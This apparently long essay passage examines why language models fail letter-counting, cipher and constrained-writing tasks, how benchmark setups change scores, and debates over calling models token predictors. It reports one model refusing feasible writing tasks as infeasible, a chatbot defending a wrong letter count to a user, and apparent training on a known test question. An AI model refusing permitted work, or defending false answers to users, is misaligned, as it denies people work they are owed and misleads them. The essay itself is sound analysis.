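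One way to test the tokeniser's role is to type "s t r a w b e r r y", which usually gives each letter its own token, so the model only has to count. But the spaces also change the text, so Boman regards this as an aid to the model and not a clean test of tokenisation. A better test would feed the network several valid splits of the same word, which requires direct access to its input.

Another option is to use a model without this kind of tokeniser. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) describes two such models, ByT5 and CANINE, as more robust on tasks about letters, though few products use such designs. This comparison doesn't isolate the tokeniser's effect either, because these models also differ from ordinary ones in their networks and training.

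Boman proposes further tests but reports no results. One would compare words of equal length that contain the letter once, twice or three times. Another would give the model a correct spelling before it answers, then a corrupted one, to find out whether the final count follows the written letters.

Existing studies give only partial answers, and their answers differ. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy in counting a letter depended strongly on how often the letter occurred, and less on how the tokeniser split the word. This suggests that the counting is harder than the spelling. Boman cites similar findings from 2024 by Fu and colleagues, in which errors increased with word length, the number of tokens and repetitions of the letter, but hardly varied with how common the word was. The small effect of word frequency differs from the cipher results, and is evidence against the idea that models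 answer by recalling text about familiar words.

Larni and colleagues attribute more to the tokeniser. They tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that included counting the letters in a word. When the models answered without thinking, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words that were a single token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With thinking, it fell from 100% to 75%. But words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so these figures don't separate the effect of the tokeniser from the effect of word length.

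Comparing English words with random strings of letters is more informative. In most tasks, the strings were the same lengths as the words, but tokenisers cut them into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for the words. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. If familiarity were what mattered, the real words should have been easier. Smaller tokens are a plausible reason for the random strings' advantage, though most comparisons showed no significant difference.

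In the same study, three Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters gave the right length 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of the time, respectively, when the prompt included four examples. Models in one family usually share a tokeniser, so the improvement most likely came from what the larger networks had learned.

Written reasoning helps because it turns the hidden letters into tokens that later passes can use, but it can also contain errors. In a sample of reasoning from *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), the model guesses that "strawberry" has eight letters, misspells it and counts nine, then spells it correctly but still counts nine. It reaches ten only when it writes a number beside each letter. The numbers work as a running total, much like the carries in written multiplication.

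By late 2025, the leading models gave the right number of r's in "strawberry" when asked directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports tests from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini all made errors on variants of the question. Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and the prompt included a confusing remark in brackets. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained models on the original question. If they did, a correct answer to it is little evidence that a model can count in general.

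In September 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) described a viral video of ChatGPT miscounting the e's in a word and then defending its answer. Examples like this show that the errors persist, but not how common they are. Among the open models that Larni and colleagues tested, most of the larger ones did well on short words but nearly always failed to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a text of 200 to 500 words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time.

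### Refusals and real violations

Researchers can trace a failure to its cause only if they know what kind of failure it was, and a score often doesn't show this. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with up to 12 requirements each. GPT-5.4 Pro met every requirement on 23.2% of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 22.4%, so by this score the two models look about equally good.

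One possible requirement was to write without a given letter. Vasileva sorted the failures to meet it by what the model had written.

| Model | Used the letter in its text | Refused | Other | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 34 | 397 | 0 | 431 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 443 | 0 | 493 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 566 | 3 | 59 | 628 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 235 | 1 | 52 | 288 |

About 92% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures were refusals saying that the task was not feasible. The checking program marked these as failures because the explanation contained the forbidden letter. About 90% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures were real attempts that broke the rule. The "other" column mostly covers replies that used the letter while restating the rule.

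These failures call for different remedies. GPT-5.4 Pro refused, so we don't know whether it could have written the text, and the obvious next step is to ask it to try anyway. It may have refused because of the number of requirements rather than the missing letter. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a researcher could use software that never picks a token containing the letter. This would prevent violations even if the network encoded spelling poorly, although the writing might get worse.

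Even the violations counted as real may include some that are not. In half of DeepSeek V4 Pro's cases, the first forbidden letter appeared within the first 1% of the reply. Vasileva attributes such early violations to models running into the forbidden letter as soon as they start writing. But the checking program, which was supposed to read only the text between two answer tags, read the whole reply when the tags were missing. They were missing in 27% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's replies. Some of the early violations may therefore come from reasoning that the model put in the reply before it began the text itself.

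### The same model in two setups

A limit can also come entirely from the software around the network. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, now reports scores for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue.

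| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra are its best scores from September, reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%.

Each row compares a model with itself, so neither its weights nor its training objective can explain the gap. Someone who saw only the standard score might have concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra could not solve nearly a third of the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with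 retained reasoning and compaction.

Both settings changed together, so the headline scores do not show how much each contributed. ARC Prize also reported results for different amounts of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% in the adapted setup. If that setting produced no hidden reasoning, there was none to preserve, and the gain must have come from how the setup handles the rest of the conversation.

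The standard score is still a fair measure of how well a model plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize uses it because every company's model then works under the same conditions. Keeping good notes is a learned skill, and GPT-6.2 Astra did better at the standard version than GPT-6 Astra had. The remaining failures therefore depend on both the software and what the network has learned.

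### When to blame the training objective

Boman's interventions all apply to a finished model, so none of them tests the training objective directly. A fault in the learned computation could come from the objective, the training text, the depth of the network or post-training. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to train networks that differ in only one of them.

Many explanations in the literature lack such a comparison. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) attributes weaknesses such as poor working memory both to attention that spreads too thinly in complex tasks and to next-token prediction, which favours completing patterns over deliberate reasoning. Both explanations could be true, but failures in finished models cannot show how much each one matters.

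The training objective best explains the failure on the star graph, where researchers did make the comparison and a change in training removed the failure on the smaller graphs. But the objective was not the whole cause, since writing the path backwards also worked.

Training on next-token prediction is also a good explanation for GPT-4's preference for likely sentences in the cipher tests, but the evidence is weaker because McCoy and colleagues did not train comparable networks on a different objective. Multiplication is a mixed case because next-token prediction made the method hard to find, but not impossible.

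The objective explains much less about the secret number, the Tower of Hanoi and ARC-AGI-3, where changes to the surrounding software were enough to overcome the limits. The depth limit on long chains of permutations does not depend on the objective. GPT-5.4 Pro's refusals probably come from post-training, where models learn when to decline a request. The car-wash mistakes could come from associations learned in pretraining, but no experiment has yet isolated the objective as their cause.

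| Task and constraint | Likeliest cause | Main evidence | What removes or reduces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cipher, no written working | Learned preference for likely text and common tasks | Errors lean towards probable sentences, as predicted | Written steps and training on reasoning, though some preference for likely text remained |
| Multiplication, no written working | Training does not find a method that fits in one pass | A two-layer network learned it after different training | Written working, or training that teaches the intermediate results |
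| Long chain of permutations, no written working | Fixed depth of the network | Theory, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ | Written steps that grow with the chain |
| Secret number, nothing stored | No record of any choice | Copies of one conversation lead to conflicting answers | A private note that the software keeps |
| Star graph, path written forwards without working | Next-token training that supplies the correct earlier nodes | Hiding those nodes in training fixed the smaller graphs | Writing the path backwards |
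| Tower of Hanoi, every move in one answer | Errors in writing out a very long text | The error rate stayed level when each move had its own request | Separate requests, with voting on each move |
| Car wash, immediate answer | Unsettled; models often fail to use a fact they have | Copying an internal state repaired one model but not another | Thinking, in some models |
| Counting letters, no written working | Weak spelling or counting in one pass, made harder by the tokeniser | Larger models of one family do better; repeated letters cause more errors | Spelling the word out and numbering the letters, or running code |
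| Text without a given letter | Refusal in GPT-5.4 Pro, rule-breaking in DeepSeek V4 Pro | Vasileva's sorting of the failures | Not yet tested separately for each kind of failure |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Earlier reasoning and history lost between requests | The same model scores 70.3% in one setup and 100% in the other | Retained reasoning and compaction |

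## Whether "token predictor" settles what a model can do

Next-token training caused the failure on the star graph, but that doesn't show that the network was "only" a token predictor. People who use the phrase tend to treat four claims as one, though each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model outputs probabilities for the next token | Look at its output |
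| Its training taught it to predict tokens | Look at how the developers trained it |
| Inside, it only associates words with other words | Study the finished network |
| Its abilities are therefore limited | Test the model, or prove a limit |

The claim about output is true of every model in the earlier experiments. The claim about training is true of pretraining but leaves out post-training. The dispute is mostly about whether these two facts support the claims about word association and limited ability.

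### Any author as a next-token predictor

Suppose a student who has to say whether 91 is prime always settles on a whole answer before writing anything. Using invented numbers, the student writes "No, 7 × 13" 60% of the time, "No, 13 × 7" 30% of the time and "Yes" 10% of the time. We can turn these figures into next-token probabilities with one rule:

p(token | text so far) = p(answers that begin with the text so far and then the token) ÷ p(answers that begin with the text so far)

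The first token is "No" with probability 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. After "No,", the next token is "7" with probability 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, and the remaining tokens are certain. Software that picked tokens with these probabilities would write "No, 7 × 13" with probability 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.6, as often as the student does. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell whether the student or the software had planned them.

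The chain rule of probability lets us describe any source of text as a next-token predictor. The probability of each token, given the tokens before it, is the probability of the text up to and including that token divided by the probability of the text before it. When we multiply these fractions together, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving the probability of the whole text. This applies to a chess program that prints its moves and to a mathematician who thinks for a year before writing a proof. If an expert can write a text, some next-token distribution produces that text as often as the expert does, so the output format alone does not rule out any ability.

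But we can't tell from the rule how hard the probabilities are to compute. Suppose each text in a collection gives a large number followed by its two prime factors. To predict the first digit of the first factor, a model has to factor the number. If the texts give the factors first, the model only has to multiply them, which is far easier. A network of fixed depth can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, so it might manage the multiplication but fail at the factoring.

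Whether training will find the right distribution is a separate question, which the theorist Eran Malach partly answered in 2023. He proved that even linear next-token predictors, which are much simpler than transformers, can learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently. The main condition is that the training text contains suitable intermediate steps. Malach uses the number of steps as a measure of how hard a function is for such a predictor.

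This is strong evidence against the idea that next-token training limits a model to simple tasks. It is weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary text, which often leaves out the steps. Published proofs, for example, seldom include the failed attempts that led to them, and nobody can write out the steps for solving an unsolved problem.

### The case for word association

The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data based on how words combine, without reference to meaning. Readers find the result coherent because they are used to text whose author meant something by it. This argument is based on the model learning from text alone and does not depend on failures under constrained prompts.

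Tyler Austin Harper drew a broader conclusion in The Atlantic in 2025, writing in a passage quoted by The Argument that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Kelsey Piper objects that Harper has since promoted the article as a reply to people who expect AI to transform employment soon. A system could lack understanding in Bender's sense and still do an accountant's work, so even if Bender is entirely right about meaning, we could not infer from that which jobs are safe.

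The claim about word association is easier to test. After "The keys to the cabinet", modern models favour "are", whereas a model that relied on neighbouring words would choose "is" to match "cabinet". Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models trained only on text with subjects and verbs side by side still made them agree in new sentences that had many words in between. In another experiment, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal state, and the model got worse at agreement, so it had been using that information.

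These results, together with the work on planned rhymes and line breaks, rule out a crude version of the claim, in which each word just triggers the next. They also make it hard to regard a model as a store of memorised conversations. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine in 1981, known as "Blockhead", which passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a giant database of possible exchanges. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner point out that they can memorise only a limited amount and that they also produce text that isn't in their training data.

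More careful sceptics accept all this but argue that models interpolate, meaning that they do well on tasks similar to their training examples and become unreliable on others. They point out that a small change of wording can make a model fail a problem it seemed to have mastered. But unless sceptics say in advance which tasks count as similar, they can attribute any success to a resemblance nobody had noticed. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on ciphers by predicting which cases would be hard before testing the models.

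Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, a model's written reasoning works like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The words don't have to describe a real line of thought, as long as they make the right answer more likely to come up.

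Kambhampati's group found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. In a 2024 study at New York University, strings of dots could replace readable reasoning. These experiments are good evidence that written reasoning can be a poor guide to what a model is doing, but weaker evidence of retrieval, because extra tokens of any kind let a network do more computation. The results also vary with the model and the task. For example, asterisks could not replace letters when GPT-4 decoded ciphers.

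Researchers also disagree about whether the mechanism matters. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replies that to trust a model, people need it to get the right answer for the right reason, especially when they can't check the result. Her research found that reasoning models used superficial shortcuts to do well on visual puzzles meant to test analogy.

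### Limits that come from the prompt

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) argues mathematically that prompting has limits. It treats a prompt as a narrow channel between a user and a system. If users may want more things than the channel can distinguish, some different requests will reach the system as the same prompt, and it will get some of them wrong however capable it is.

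One of their examples is a patient whose pain has an exact level between 0 and 1 but who reports it on a ten-point scale. Every level from 0.6 up to 0.7 becomes a report of 7. The best a model can do with that report is to assume the middle value, 0.65. If all levels are equally likely, the average squared error is

0.1² ÷ 12 ≈ 0.0008,

which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03. More training data cannot reduce this, because the report does not contain the missing information.

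A safety rule can have a similar effect. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of needing urgent care, but the rule prevents the model from giving a figure above 60%. The model's answer will be too low even if it has computed the correct figure. Mguni and colleagues measure this error by how far the permitted probabilities are from the correct ones, and prove that no improvement in the model can remove it while the rule stays in place.

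Both results are good evidence that a model working from a prompt cannot do everything, but they have nothing to do with token prediction. A human doctor who received only the number 7, or whose employer capped the estimate, would face the same limits. Mguni and colleagues assume a highly capable solver, and suggest that images or external memory could help by giving the system more information. Their argument is more relevant to interpreting failures under constrained prompts, because it shows that a prompt can make a task impossible for any solver.

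### The objective and the finished system

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because pretraining minimises errors in next-token prediction, a model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. They argue that this inference is mistaken because it ignores post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

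The point about objectives applies to every model, including base models, which the point about post-training doesn't cover because they have had none. In an early example from 2017, Alec Radford at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. According to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, the network was one of the best systems of its time at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, though nobody had trained it to do that. Angry reviews continue differently from happy ones, so tracking the mood of a review helped the network predict the next character.

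Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, generalised from such cases in 2023, saying that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". That goes too far in the other direction. Good prediction requires understanding only when the training text can't be predicted without it, and a shortcut is often enough. On the star graph, networks predicted every node after the first choice almost perfectly without learning to find a path.

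An argument that commits the redescription fallacy may still have a true conclusion, and a particular model may indeed be unable to reason. Millière and Buckner accept that the training objective and data plausibly constrain what a model can learn, and that complexity theory can prove limits for some designs. They reject the idea that such facts usually settle what a model can do without a study of the trained model.

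Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in the Astral Codex Ten post by comparing models with people. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction. A monk can even take a vow of celibacy, though his brain evolved because it helped his ancestors have children. Alexander thinks calling a model "just" a next-token predictor is the same mistake as calling the monk "just" a reproduction machine.

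Alexander goes further by comparing language models to the brain. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next and correcting itself when it is wrong. When a tiger appears, the best way to predict what comes next is to know something about tigers. A child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". On this view, people are next-token predictors at the same level as language models, except that their tokens are sensations.

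The comparison holds only in part. Predictive coding is a theory about the brain, and Alexander supports it mainly by citing a definition from Wikipedia and saying that neuroscientists increasingly regard it as important. A person can change what comes next by running away from the tiger, but a network's outputs during pretraining don't change the text it learns from. People also learn from pain and pleasure, which are closer to the rewards in post-training. And a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, while a person doesn't output probabilities for sensations. Alexander calls the analogy close but not exact and describes the addition example as an oversimplification.

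The argument doesn't need the comparison with the brain, because the example of the monk already shows that a system shaped by one goal need not pursue or compute that goal in everything it does. But no comparison of this kind can show that models think. Two systems can both learn by prediction and end up with very different abilities, depending on what they predict and how they are built. Alexander accepts this and expects a model's strengths and weaknesses to reflect the task it learned from. Models showed weaknesses of this kind in the cipher experiments.

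### What post-training changes

Piper mainly argues that chatbots are no longer simple predictors. In The Argument, Piper repeated the question about the president in 1880 and told GPT-2 to answer in iambic pentameter. GPT-2 treated the instruction as part of a text to continue and wrote about a question that "Mrs. Taylor" had left unanswered. A modern chatbot tries to write the verse. Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see in AI comes from work done after the next-token predictor is finished.

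The contrast is real, but it exaggerates the effect of post-training because GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, as Piper acknowledges. A fair test would compare a large base model with the chatbot made from it. Piper also argues that if models could only produce the most likely next token, they couldn't write surprising text on request. This argument is weaker, because the probabilities depend on the prompt, and surprising text is a likely continuation of a request for it.

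One of Piper's readers argued the opposite in a comment, saying that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage because fine-tuning only shifts the probabilities and almost all the information comes from the base model.

A standard formula for training with rewards helps to show what each side gets right. Developers often want a model to earn more reward without moving too far from the model they started with. They can express this by maximising

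average reward − β × D,

where D measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones (technically, the average of the logarithm of new probability ÷ old probability, taken over the new model's answers). The number β sets how much the movement costs. The best possible solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β).

Suppose the base model answers correctly 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2. The correct answer's weight is 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48, and the wrong answers' combined weight is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The new probability of a correct answer is therefore 1.48 ÷ (1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%. The next table shows why training would not go further.

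| Share of correct answers | Average reward | Cost of moving (β × D) | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Piper can point out that a rare answer has become the usual one. The 60% now depends on whether the answer is correct, which pretraining never measured, and is no longer an estimate of how often anyone would write that answer on the internet. In that sense, it is incomplete to say that training taught the model to predict text.

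The reader can point out that the formula includes the old probability, so training has only reweighted answers that the base model could already give. Two answers that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. β determines how much the base model's probabilities matter.

| Correct answers before | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.1 |
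|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row matters less than it seems, because a language model almost never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. The more serious obstacle is that the formula describes an ideal end point, while in practice training can reward a correct answer only after the model produces one. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, its first success will take about a million attempts on average. Developers can reduce the number of attempts needed by starting with easier problems or rewarding correct steps, and the model can then build on what it has learned. After several rounds, it may reliably give answers that the base model would practically never have produced.

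The reader is right about the form of the change, and Piper is right that the change can be large, but neither point settles what a model can do. A reweighted next-token distribution is still a next-token distribution, and by the chain rule of probability, next-token distributions can also describe an expert's answers.

Early post-training seems to have changed how models responded more than what knowledge they had. The New Atlantis notes that the base version of GPT-4 and the version trained on human preferences did about equally well across a wide range of tests, though on an economics exam the base version scored 90% and the other scored 77%. That comparison is from 2023, before developers began training models on a large scale with rewards for correct reasoning.

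### Prediction error and ability

OpenAI has since published figures that help separate the contributions of pretraining and post-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. On that view, "token predictor" describes where a model's ability comes from and is no reason to expect little of it.

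The measure is log-perplexity, the average error that pretraining reduces. OpenAI calculated it for its base models on internal code held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives three of the values. The last column converts each value into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
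|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

A small increase per token, from 40% to 47%, compounds over a passage. Over 1,000 tokens, a difference of 0.15 in natural log probability per token adds up to 150, so the later model gives the correct passage a probability about 10⁶⁵ times as high. Once a model has learned the easy regularities of code, such as where brackets go, most of its remaining room for improvement is on tokens that depend on what the program is for.

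Progress on this measure has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note from the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. On these lines, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. The recent mathematical results came in the same period.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) finds it fascinating that a measure that scores only token prediction still tracks so well what models seem able to do. Raschka credits pretraining with giving a model knowledge, post-training with letting the model access it, and the surrounding software with letting the model apply it.

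The figures also show that prediction error is an incomplete measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that prediction error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This supports Piper's view for those years, but prediction error has fallen since then, which makes it hard to maintain that almost all of a model's intelligence comes from post-training.

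There are some doubts about the data. OpenAI changed its tokeniser after GPT-4, and it isn't clear that the published figures correct for this. A tokeniser that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces makes each token harder to predict, so the flat stretch could hide some real improvement. OpenAI also says the amount of held-back code was small.

Open models, whose weights can be downloaded, show a similar division. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on a general index of ability still rose over time, 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured prediction on code or on web text. If the estimate is right, roughly half of the recent progress in open models came from something other than better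 prediction, though Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models.

Prediction error cannot tell us which tasks a model will manage, either. Here is an invented example with two yes-or-no questions.

| | Probability of the right answer, question 1 | Question 2 | Average error | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 2 of 2 |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1 of 2 |

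Model B is the better predictor on average, but if each model gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, model A gets more questions right. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which value of log-perplexity. This counts against sceptics who infer from the training objective that models can't do much, and equally against anyone who expects a lower prediction error to bring a particular ability.

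### What the Riemann proof shows

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

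On the day of the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So many people took the title as an insult to the models that he added a note explaining that it was ironic.

The proof refutes any argument that a system outputting next-token probabilities can only repeat what people have already written, or can contribute nothing to hard mathematics. There was no published proof to copy. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a different proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians some months earlier, but it became public only hours after Alpöge's. The result also shows that predictions about such limits have been unreliable. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

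It is less clear how much the model contributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result came from a mathematician, a model and a proof checker together, so it is not a test of the model alone.

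An unreliable system can achieve much more with a checker. Suppose a model proposes a correct next step only 1% of the time, but the proof checker Lean rejects every wrong one. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct step is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. In Kambhampati's account of reasoning models, a system working in mathematics or programming can learn what valid steps look like, put together a plausible result and have other software verify it, without learning a general method of reasoning.

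That account is compatible with the Riemann proof but leaves much of it unexplained. Checking only helps if correct proposals are common enough to find, and random text would never produce 17 million valid lines. The model's proposals must have been far better than chance on problems that nobody had solved. Not every recent result depends on a checker, either. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a question about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly the same distance apart. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model did so by reasoning in text, without Lean. OpenAI has released only a rewritten summary of that reasoning, which limits what outsiders can learn about the mechanism.

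The proof also can't show how far the ability extends. Williams says the kind of intelligence behind it may not carry over to less abstract work, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A proof has an exact standard of success that a computer can apply millions of times, and most other work does not.

A correct proof also doesn't show what happened inside the network. To learn that, researchers would need to intervene on its internal states, as they did with the rhymes and line breaks, but on much longer reasoning. Mathematicians can at least examine the finished argument for new ideas. If it combines known techniques on an enormous scale, that would fit Kambhampati's account fairly well, although people also make discoveries by combining known techniques. If it contains a concept with no clear precedent, it will be much harder to explain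 the proof as retrieval. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract and reconstruct the ideas.
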